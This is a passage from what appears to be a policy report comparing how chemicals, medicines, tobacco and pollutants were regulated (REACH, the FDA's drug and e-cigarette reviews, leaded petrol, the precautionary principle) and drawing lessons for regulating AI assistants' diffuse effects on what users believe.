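Europe used to have much the same problem with existing chemicals. From 1981, companies had to test new substances even if they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, but about 100,000 older ones could stay on sale untested. After 1993, public authorities had to assess the risks of the older ones, and they put only 141 on their priority lists.

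In 2007, the EU replaced this system with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH assigns the burdens differently at each stage.

At registration, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must file a dossier on its properties and safe use. The regulation calls this principle "no data, no market". The required data increase with the tonnage, from basic tests at one tonne to long-term studies at the highest volumes. The deadlines for existing chemicals ran from 2010, for the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances, to 2018.

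Registration is much less strict than the approval of a medicine. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks that a dossier is complete, but the company does not have to persuade anyone that the substance is safe before selling it. "No data, no market" therefore puts the burden of production on the company and leaves the burden of persuasion for later.

Authorisation puts both burdens on the producer, but only for substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. ECHA's candidate list has about 250 entries, and the EU has made 59 entries subject to authorisation. After a set date, nobody may use those substances without permission. An applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

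Sweden challenged the Commission's decision to let a company keep selling lead chromate pigments for certain paints despite uncertainty about whether safer pigments would work. In 2019, the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation. It held that the applicant must show that there are no suitable alternatives, and that the Commission must refuse if significant uncertainty remains. Uncertainty about alternatives therefore counted against the company, whereas uncertainty about protective equipment was one reason EPA lost its methylene chloride rule.

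Even when using a chemical requires authorisation, a company that applies in time can continue using it until the Commission decides, so a slow decision benefits the company.

Restriction works like the American system. A national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must show an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 very persistent chemicals. ECHA's committees were still evaluating the proposal three years later.

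| Stage | Who supplies the evidence? | Who loses if it falls short? | What happens meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals | Mainly EPA, with some power to order tests | EPA | Sale continues |
| US, new chemicals since 2016 | The producer, if EPA asks for more | Mainly the producer | Production waits |
| EU registration | The producer | The producer, but only if the dossier is incomplete | Sale waits for registration |
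| EU authorisation | The applicant | The applicant | Use continues if the application was on time |
| EU restriction | The authority, using producers' dossiers | The authority | Sale continues |

In 2020, the Commission announced plans to strengthen REACH. It postponed the revision several times, and its internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall said that there would be no proposal because companies needed legal certainty. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), this appears to rule out a duty to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. The Commission may still ask for more data on low-volume chemicals by amending the regulation's annexes, which does not require a vote on a new law.

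### What the comparison shows

The clearest difference is in the amount of data. By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances in Europe. EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals in its first quarter-century or so. The figures are not directly comparable, because a dossier may contain old studies or estimates from similar chemicals. But Europe's record before REACH also supports the view that putting the burden on producers yields more data. A 1999 survey found a full set of basic public data for only 14 per cent of Europe's high-volume chemicals, not much better than the 7 per cent in the United States. At that time, Europe had not yet placed a stricter burden on the producers of those chemicals.

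Companies submitted many dossiers, but the quality was often poor. In 2018, ECHA found important safety information missing from nearly three-quarters of the dossiers it checked. It often chose dossiers that looked doubtful, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. Still, a company that can sell as soon as its dossier appears complete has little reason to improve it. ECHA can demand the missing data, but the substance usually stays on sale while the company produces them. The EU has since raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA checks from 5 to 20 per cent.

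An AI company required to file a yearly study would have the same incentive. A law would need auditors who can reject a weak study, and some consequence when they do.

The evidence on harm avoided is weaker. When the Commission proposed REACH in 2003, it suggested that the health benefits might be worth €50 billion over 30 years, but that figure came from an assumption about how much disease better regulation would prevent. ECHA later estimated that the restrictions authorities proposed between 2016 and 2020 would bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion a year, four times the costs. This estimate is also a forecast, though it concerns specific substances and uses, and it comes from the part of REACH where the authorities bear the burden of persuasion. Producers' data may have made that burden easier to meet, but nobody has measured by how much.

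European regulators know much more about chemicals now that the law requires data, but they must still act to restrict one, and that can take years. This is a reason to combine a duty to produce evidence with a deadline or a default rule that makes delay bad for the producer.

In 2003 the Commission forecast that the direct cost to the chemicals industry would be €2.3 billion over 11 years. If that was about right, the cost was roughly €107,000 for each substance registered by 2018. Large companies can easily afford this, but it could stop a small company from selling a few tonnes of a new substance.

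The best evidence on innovation comes from Europe before REACH, when new chemicals needed tests and old ones did not. Companies therefore had a reason to keep using an old chemical even if a new one was safer. The American act gives existing chemicals a similar advantage, and the 2016 amendments increased it by tightening the rules for new ones. An AI law that required evidence only for new models would likewise protect the assistant that 300 million people already use from a better competitor.

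It is hard to say whether REACH itself slowed innovation. Europe's share of world chemical sales fell by about half in the two decades after 2003, but China's industry grew enormously over the same period and European energy prices rose. The comparison is also complicated because American companies face more injury lawsuits, which give them a reason to be careful regardless of what EPA does, and because states such as California have their own chemicals rules. The two systems also affect each other, since a company that tests a substance for Europe can use the results in the United States, and EPA can read the published dossiers.

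The EU could list the studies it wanted under REACH because toxicologists had already agreed on standard methods for most of them, including how long to expose the animals and what to count. No standard method exists for measuring whether an AI assistant weakens its users' habit of checking what it tells them. If a legislature demanded a similar dossier from AI companies today, each company would have to invent its own test, and regulators could not compare one assistant with another.

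## What did requiring proof before sale achieve for medicines and tobacco?

American law on medicines and new tobacco products demands more than the data that European chemicals law requires. Producers must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product should be on sale before they can sell it. This rule removed many useless drugs from the market, but also delayed some good ones and probably prevented others. For e-cigarettes, the FDA must judge each product's effect on the whole population. It has refused nearly every application, yet thousands of unauthorised products are on sale.

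### Safety in 1938, effectiveness in 1962

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, and no law required it to check anything else. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, 105 patients died. The FDA had no authority over drug safety and, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

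A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency. It passed after the deaths. From 1938 a company had to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but could go ahead if FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. The company therefore bore the burden of production, but the default still favoured sale, much as it later did for new chemicals under the 1976 act.

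Even this limited power kept thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing it, did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW recounts. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 cases worldwide. About 20,000 American patients had taken the drug in a loosely supervised trial.

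Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The amendments also changed the default, so that a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it.

### What a drug company must show

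A company with a new pill for high blood pressure must test it on people who have the condition. It randomly assigns some to the pill and others to a dummy pill or an existing treatment, then measures everyone's blood pressure after a fixed time. If the pill lowers blood pressure by more than chance would explain, and its side effects are acceptable given that benefit, the FDA can approve it for that use.

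For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly better than a placebo in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. This requirement is strict enough to deter the bluffing that Bates and colleagues describe. If each trial costs $10 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose money on average by testing it, even if approval were worth $10 billion.

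A premarket drug trial depends on a defined use, which determines whom researchers study and what they measure. It also needs an outcome that they can observe within months or a few years. A comparison group is easy to find because hardly anyone is taking a drug that is not yet on sale. Proof of a benefit also lets FDA weigh that benefit against the risks. It can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that prolongs life, but even mild ones would not be justified in a drug that does nothing.

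The requirement to prove effectiveness removed many drugs that doctors had been prescribing for years. The Neal Museum notes that the government reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the FDA had judged 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 ineffective, so nearly a third of those with a final judgement had failed. Everyday experience had not exposed them. Patients often recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees them recover may credit the drug.

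### What trials miss

A drug can pass its trials and still have a serious side effect. Suppose none of the 3,000 patients in its trials suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the trials give good evidence only against rates higher than 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. Among 10 million users, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 cases.

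A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy young patient may suspect the new drug. A modest rise in a common illness is harder to notice. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people like those in a trial have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 15. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people per group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks in one group and 22 or 23 in the other. A trial of that size would find no significant difference more than three times in four. If 20 million people then took the drug for a year, it would cause 100,000 heart attacks.

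The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after trials involving about 5,000 people. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

Stronger evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among about 2,600 people, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) multiplied the added risk found in trials by the number of people taking the drug, and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

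Post-market monitoring is supposed to catch what the trials miss. FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, but most side effects go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. Reports are most useful when the illness is rare and appears soon after treatment. FDA also searches insurance and medical records for patterns, which works better for common illnesses, but only if the harm leads someone to seek treatment.

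Since 2007, the FDA has had broad power to order safety studies after approval, but a company whose drug is already on sale has less reason to hurry. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin and colleagues, 2017) found that companies had not even started about a fifth of the studies the FDA requested in 2009 and 2010. Monitoring still finds many safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010, and 71 later had a safety withdrawal, a new serious warning or a safety alert.

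A regulator trying to tell whether people are losing the habit of checking claims would have less evidence, because nobody records the claims people fail to check the way doctors record heart attacks, whatever their cause.

### The cost of keeping drugs waiting

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's model, based on earlier trends in the drug market, predicted that the number would have stayed near 40 without the amendments. He estimated that their net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

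Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require similar proof of effectiveness. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. That is a large effect, but it explains only part of the decline, and Peltzman had blamed the amendments for all of it.

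Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He judged the value of drugs largely from what people bought, and concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money. But that method is reliable only if doctors and patients learn fairly quickly which drugs work, and the review of older drugs suggests that they often did not. Proof may also increase demand for good drugs, because doctors are more willing to prescribe something new if they trust the evidence.

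From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This suggests that some of the earlier delay had protected nobody. FDA could shorten the delay by hiring staff, without asking companies for less evidence.

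Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best standard of proof for different diseases by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. They estimated that this chance should be about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, a single standard can keep effective drugs from some patients and expose others to too much risk.

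FDA officials also have a reason to prefer delay. If they approve a dangerous drug, victims and newspapers can name it. People who die while a good drug awaits approval rarely know that it would have saved them. Placing a strict burden of proof on producers can therefore itself cause diffuse harm. The same could happen with AI if a slow approval process withheld a tool that would have corrected many people's false beliefs.

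### A test for the whole population

Tobacco law is a closer precedent for diffuse harm, because regulators must also consider people who do not use the product. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, FDA "shall deny" an application for a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". As the Fifth Circuit explained in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), FDA must weigh the risks and benefits "to the population as a whole", including how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and non-users to start.

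A flavoured e-cigarette can seem to pass because it has a net benefit, yet leave the population worse off than a plainer product would. Suppose a mango-flavoured e-cigarette persuades 10,000 smokers to switch, each of whom gains four years of life, and attracts 20,000 teenagers who would not have used nicotine, each of whom loses one year. The net gain is 20,000 years. If a tobacco-flavoured version would persuade 8,000 smokers to switch and attract only 2,000 teenagers, its net gain would be 30,000 years. The mango flavour persuades 2,000 more smokers but attracts 18,000 more teenagers, so its net gain is 10,000 years smaller.

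FDA has judged most flavoured products by this comparison. It looked for a randomised trial, a study following the same people over time, or other strong evidence that the flavour helped more smokers switch or cut down than tobacco flavour did. NicQuid, which makes e-cigarette liquids, submitted surveys taken at a single point in time. FDA rejected the surveys because they did not cover NicQuid's own products or compare flavours.

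To assess the risk to young people, FDA relied largely on evidence about flavoured e-cigarettes in general, including an estimate that up to 2.55 million young people used them in 2022. In effect, it presumed that a flavoured product would attract teenagers, and the company had to show a benefit large enough to outweigh that risk. FDA therefore did not have to prove how many teenagers would take up each new liquid.

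### Refusals and delay

FDA extended the act to e-cigarettes in 2016, when millions were already on the market. It let existing products stay while their makers prepared applications, which were due by September 2020. GAO's *Tobacco Products* reports that FDA received just over 1,000 applications for tobacco products in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in the following two years. Each flavour and strength can count as a separate product, and one company applied for over 17 million.

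FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026) gives the results for e-cigarettes between October 2019 and September 2024. FDA considers these results accurate to within about 10 per cent.

| Result | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Refused at the first administrative check | 19.6 million |
| Refused because necessary information was missing | 5.2 million |
| Denied after further review | 1.3 million |
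| Authorised | 34 |

FDA authorised about 1 in 38,000 of the products that reached a final decision. Many applications were little more than lists of flavours, so this ratio overstates how often serious attempts failed. The number of authorised vapour products had risen to 39 by May 2026, according to *Final Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* from NACS, a retail trade group.

The law gives FDA 180 days to decide on a tobacco application. GAO found that reviews took 507 days on average between 2018 and 2025, and that by the end of 2025 FDA had still not finished reviewing almost 132,000 of the applications from 2020 and 2021. A court order had allowed e-cigarettes with timely applications to stay on the market for up to a year during review. The HHS inspector general's audit, *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*, found that FDA could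 not finish its reviews within that year.

It is illegal to sell an e-cigarette without authorisation, but GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) describes shops selling thousands of unauthorised products. The default rule therefore puts companies that obey it at a disadvantage and may help those that do not. The act's premarket review covers only products introduced after February 2007, so ordinary cigarettes, the most dangerous product on the market, never had to pass it.

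It is hard to say how much the population standard has improved health. The number of American school students who vape fell from about 5.4 million in 2019 to 1.6 million in 2024. The FDA's enforcement may have contributed, but so may the pandemic and the raising of the legal age for buying tobacco to 21. Restrictions on flavours can also do harm. Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that state and local restrictions on flavoured e-cigarettes led to higher cigarette sales.

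### The courts and the present state of e-cigarette policy

Two companies whose applications FDA had refused argued that it had changed the rules after they applied. FDA's earlier guidance had suggested that they would probably not need new long-term studies, but the agency then turned them down for lacking a randomised trial, a long-term study or similarly strong evidence. The Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that the appeals court was wrong to call the refusals arbitrary (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*). Justice Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion that FDA had reasonably allowed some flexibility about the form of the evidence (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape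 dispute*).

Flexibility helps a company that can find a cheaper way to prove its case, but it also leaves companies unsure what proof will be enough. In NicQuid, decided in August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that FDA's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavour was a binding rule, so FDA should have announced it and invited comments first. The Supreme Court had not considered this procedural fault. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the refusals and told FDA to reconsider. *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, points out that the court was not deciding whether FDA may consider such comparisons.

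FDA has meanwhile become more lenient. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an internal memo that found no statistically significant difference between the fruit and tobacco flavours in helping smokers switch. FDA said Glas did not have to show an added benefit, because its devices have a lock that makes young people unlikely to use them. If the lock works, the decision is consistent with the population standard, since a smaller risk needs a smaller benefit to outweigh it. Glas in effect rebutted the presumption about flavours by changing the product's design.

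The same month, FDA issued guidance that could let more unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto the market, a change that is harder to reconcile with the act. Senior officials in its tobacco centre did not know the decision was coming, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Health groups, paediatricians and parents sued in July, arguing that the policy lets companies avoid the review that Congress required (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

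In September, two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria (2026) and several Texas businesses also sued FDA over its rule on applications and its long delays. FDA announced the same month that it was reconsidering how it reviews nicotine products. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) welcomes this, arguing that the present system keeps safer alternatives from smokers. FDA can already move faster when it chooses. In *CTP Acting Director Statement*, Koplow (2026) says that FDA authorised six nicotine pouches three months after starting their scientific review, although Altria notes that the applications had been pending for much longer.

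### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

A new feature of the AI assistant could meet most of the conditions that make drug trials work. Suppose the company wants to add a tool that summarises the news, which has a defined use and which nobody has yet. The company could give it to a random half of 100,000 volunteers, then test after three months how much both groups knew about the news and how many false stories they believed. This would be far cheaper than a drug trial, because the company could recruit and test people online. It would also show whether the tool helped people learn the news, which could be weighed against any false beliefs it caused.

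The assistant as a whole is much harder to test. People use it for tax questions, essays and medical worries, so no single outcome covers all its uses. It already has 300 million users, which makes a fair comparison group hard to find. It might also improve some kinds of knowledge while weakening others. Tobacco regulators can weigh smokers who quit against teenagers who start, because both outcomes affect health. It is less clear how many corrected beliefs in conspiracy theories would make up for a million people checking fewer claims.

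Tobacco law's attention to non-users covers only part of the problem. In its flavour decisions, the FDA considers non-users mainly because they may start using the product, and surveys can show how many do. But the assistant can also affect people who never use it.

The length of reviews is another obstacle. A pill contains the same drug for decades, but if a company makes a new AI model every six months, two newer models would be ready before a review as long as FDA's average of 507 days ended. The company could ask for permission to make small changes without a full review, and FDA is working on a quicker process for such changes to tobacco products. But a small change to an AI product can have a large effect, as instructing GPT-4o to be truthful did.

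A law that suddenly required approval for every AI product already in use would also repeat the e-cigarette problem. The regulator would have to either remove products that hundreds of millions of people rely on or leave them on the market while it reviewed the applications. Exempting existing products, as Congress exempted cigarettes, would give them the same advantage over newer rivals that old chemicals had.

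The FDA's presumption about flavours is easier to adapt. A regulator could identify a feature that experiments have linked to false beliefs, such as training an assistant to flatter its users, and presume that any product with that feature carries the same risk. The company would then have to show a benefit that outweighs the risk or a safeguard that removes it. The regulator would still need good experiments on the feature, but it would not have to measure each assistant's effect on a whole society.

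## How has environmental law acted before harm was proved?

Environmental regulators have often restricted a pollutant while scientists still disagreed about whether it did harm. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. Strong versions of the principle also require polluters to prove that a pollutant is safe. Leaded petrol is the past case most like a diffuse epistemic harm, since it probably lowered the IQ of many millions of people by a few points each without their noticing.

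### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one reason for waiting, so a government can still place the whole burden of proof on its regulator, as long as it doesn't require certainty.

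Judge Christopher Weeramantry set out the strong form of the precautionary principle in a dissent at the International Court of Justice (1995). New Zealand had asked the Court to examine France's underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls. The majority dismissed the request because the Court's 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests. Weeramantry thought the Court should have considered the danger, which raised the question of who had to prove it.

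France held almost all the information. According to New Zealand, France had not revealed where it drilled the test shafts, and had allowed only three limited scientific visits to one atoll and none to the other. A claimant in that position may be unable to prove its case even if it is right. Weeramantry therefore described a principle under which the Court would presume the tests dangerous until France proved them safe. He considered this principle well enough established to use, but instead asked whether New Zealand had produced enough evidence to require an answer, and found that it had. He added that France could defeat the claim with an environmental impact assessment if the tests were safe.

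The International Court of Justice has not adopted the strong form of the precautionary principle. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, it held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

Weeramantry's point about information better supports shifting the burden of production than shifting the burden of persuasion. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, or "forever chemicals", seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, as Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). A duty to disclose would have been enough to reveal that finding. A duty to prove safety would do more only if the company had never looked for harm, or if nobody could tell whether the chemicals were safe.

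Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. Their argument is hard to apply to a gradual loss of the habit of checking claims, which, unlike extinction, may be neither serious nor irreversible.

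### Restriction has risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If nobody may take a step that could cause serious harm, a government cannot allow a risky product. It cannot ban the product either, because people could turn to something worse or lose a benefit they need. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

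The oil industry's preferred substitute for lead in petrol was MTBE, which was cheap and reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States, according to McGarity's *MTBE*. A regulator who had to be certain of avoiding serious harm could have allowed neither lead nor MTBE. McGarity nevertheless draws a precautionary lesson, because he finds five points at which Congress or EPA could have prevented or greatly reduced the crisis.

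The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the best reply to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. It must also be consistent, meaning that it must not rule out the precaution it recommends. Suppose a rule restricts any product for which there is a credible scientific account of how it could harm millions of people. If lead meets that condition but gradually reducing it does not, the rule recommends the reduction. If both meet it, the regulator needs a more demanding version.

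Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a stricter kind of precaution, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under three narrow conditions. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, care little about the gains they give up, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose another option. Withdrawing the AI assistant would fail the second condition because its 300 million users would give up a great deal.

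Steel's reply refutes the charge that precaution is incoherent, but it doesn't settle how much evidence to demand, which depends on the consequences of error. It also doesn't answer practical objections. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can distort priorities, excuse protectionism and stifle innovation, and recommends rules for particular uses of AI instead of general ones.

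American law already had a check similar to Steel's. Before EPA bans a fuel additive, it must find that the likely replacement will not produce emissions that endanger health as much. That check could easily have missed the damage from MTBE, because it covers only emissions and MTBE leaked from tanks.

### Leaded petrol and "show me the data"

Engineers discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. After at least 11 men died making or handling the concentrated compound, the manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925. The Surgeon General, who headed the federal Public Health Service, then called a conference, but he had no legal power to ban the product.

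Speakers at the conference proposed opposite burdens of proof. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the manufacturer, Ethyl, promised that it would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". M. de M. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, suggested withholding leaded petrol until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. Kehoe's rule prevailed, and *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that it delayed controls for nearly four decades.

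The physiologist Yandell Henderson had explained a month earlier why such a rule would be hard to satisfy. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He also told the conference that 999 doctors in 1,000 would miss a mild case in someone who had inhaled the lead (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

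The Surgeon General appointed seven experts to investigate leaded gasoline. Their report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney et al., 1926), found "at present no good grounds" for a ban. The experts stressed that they had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They therefore wanted the government to continue the investigation with public money.

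The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research on leaded gasoline to the industry, which had built his laboratory and paid his salary. Kehoe later wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. So the critics bore the burden of persuasion, while the industry controlled most of the evidence they needed to meet it. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

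The committee's decision to allow sales was defensible on the evidence it had. The government made a worse mistake later, when it made the provisional permission permanent. Nobody independent had to carry out the studies, and the permission had no date on which it would lapse without them.

### *Ethyl* and the power to act on a risk

In 1970 Congress let EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA first proposed limits on lead in gasoline for health reasons in 1972, when few published studies supported them. The official who drafted the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would defend it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The final 1973 rule required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

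The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove that harm had occurred or was at least probable. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger means a risk of harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes undamaged. The worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be, so a small chance of a great harm can be enough. This is close to the threshold calculation based on the consequences of error, although the court put no numbers on it.

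Wright gave four reasons why certainty might come too late. The feared effects would take a lifetime of exposure to appear. Lead was everywhere, so researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison. It also reached people from several sources. Finally, it would be wrong to poison volunteers to speed up the research. EPA could therefore draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected connections, though not from "hunches or wild guesses".

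Ethyl also argued that EPA had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. The court replied with a hypothetical in which petrol put 30 micrograms of lead into a given amount of blood and food added another 30. Neither amount was dangerous alone, but the total of 60 was. On Ethyl's reasoning, EPA could never regulate either source. The court let EPA consider the total and reduce the source that was easiest to control.

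That reasoning would help a regulator that could measure the combined effect of several AI assistants but not their separate effects. But EPA started with more evidence than a regulator of AI would have. The manufacturers barely disputed that lead was toxic in high concentrations, that people could absorb it from the air, or that petrol supplied about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. The corresponding evidence on heavy AI use consists of short experiments and conflicting studies of doctors.

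*Ethyl* allowed EPA to regulate by showing a significant risk of harm rather than harm itself. EPA still bore the burden of persuasion, but the court reviewed its judgement leniently, requiring only a rational basis for it.

EPA regulated leaded petrol to protect health before there was convincing evidence that fairly low exposure to lead reduces children's IQ, the harm for which leaded petrol is now best known. That evidence first appeared in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. EPA had mainly relied on changes in the blood, which it took as an early sign of damage to the nervous system. The health rule was only partly responsible for the shift to unleaded petrol, because new cars from 1975 needed catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruined the converters.

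### What the delay cost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. The average was 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970.

The researchers estimated this loss indirectly. They took blood-lead levels from national surveys of 11,616 young children, beginning in 1976, and used petrol consumption to estimate levels for earlier years. They applied the link between lead and IQ found in a pooled analysis of children in several countries. The total covers the loss from all sources of lead, including paint, so petrol caused only part of it. An error in the estimated link would affect the result for every generation.

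Researchers could detect a loss of 2.6 IQ points (about 0.17 standard deviations) by testing about 520 people in each group, if they had a proper comparison group. But one would have been hard to find, because roughly nine in ten or more Americans born between 1951 and 1980 had childhood blood-lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which doctors were later told to act. National averages would not have revealed the problem either, because IQ scores were rising for other reasons even as lead held them down.

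Doctors may also overlook such losses because they judge them one patient at a time. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call a chemical's effect on a child "clinically insignificant" even when the effect across a population is large.

The early critics of lead were right, but that does not show that early critics usually are. A 1958 law barred food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after studies in rats, but Congress blocked the ban. Later research found that the rats' tumours formed through a process that does not seem to occur in people, and in 2000 federal toxicologists removed saccharin from their list of suspected carcinogens.

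### The Benzene case

Four years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this kind of precaution in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1. It relied on a policy of assuming that a cancer-causing chemical has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise.

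The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA had avoided that duty and exceeded its powers by making industry prove a safe level. The evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980).

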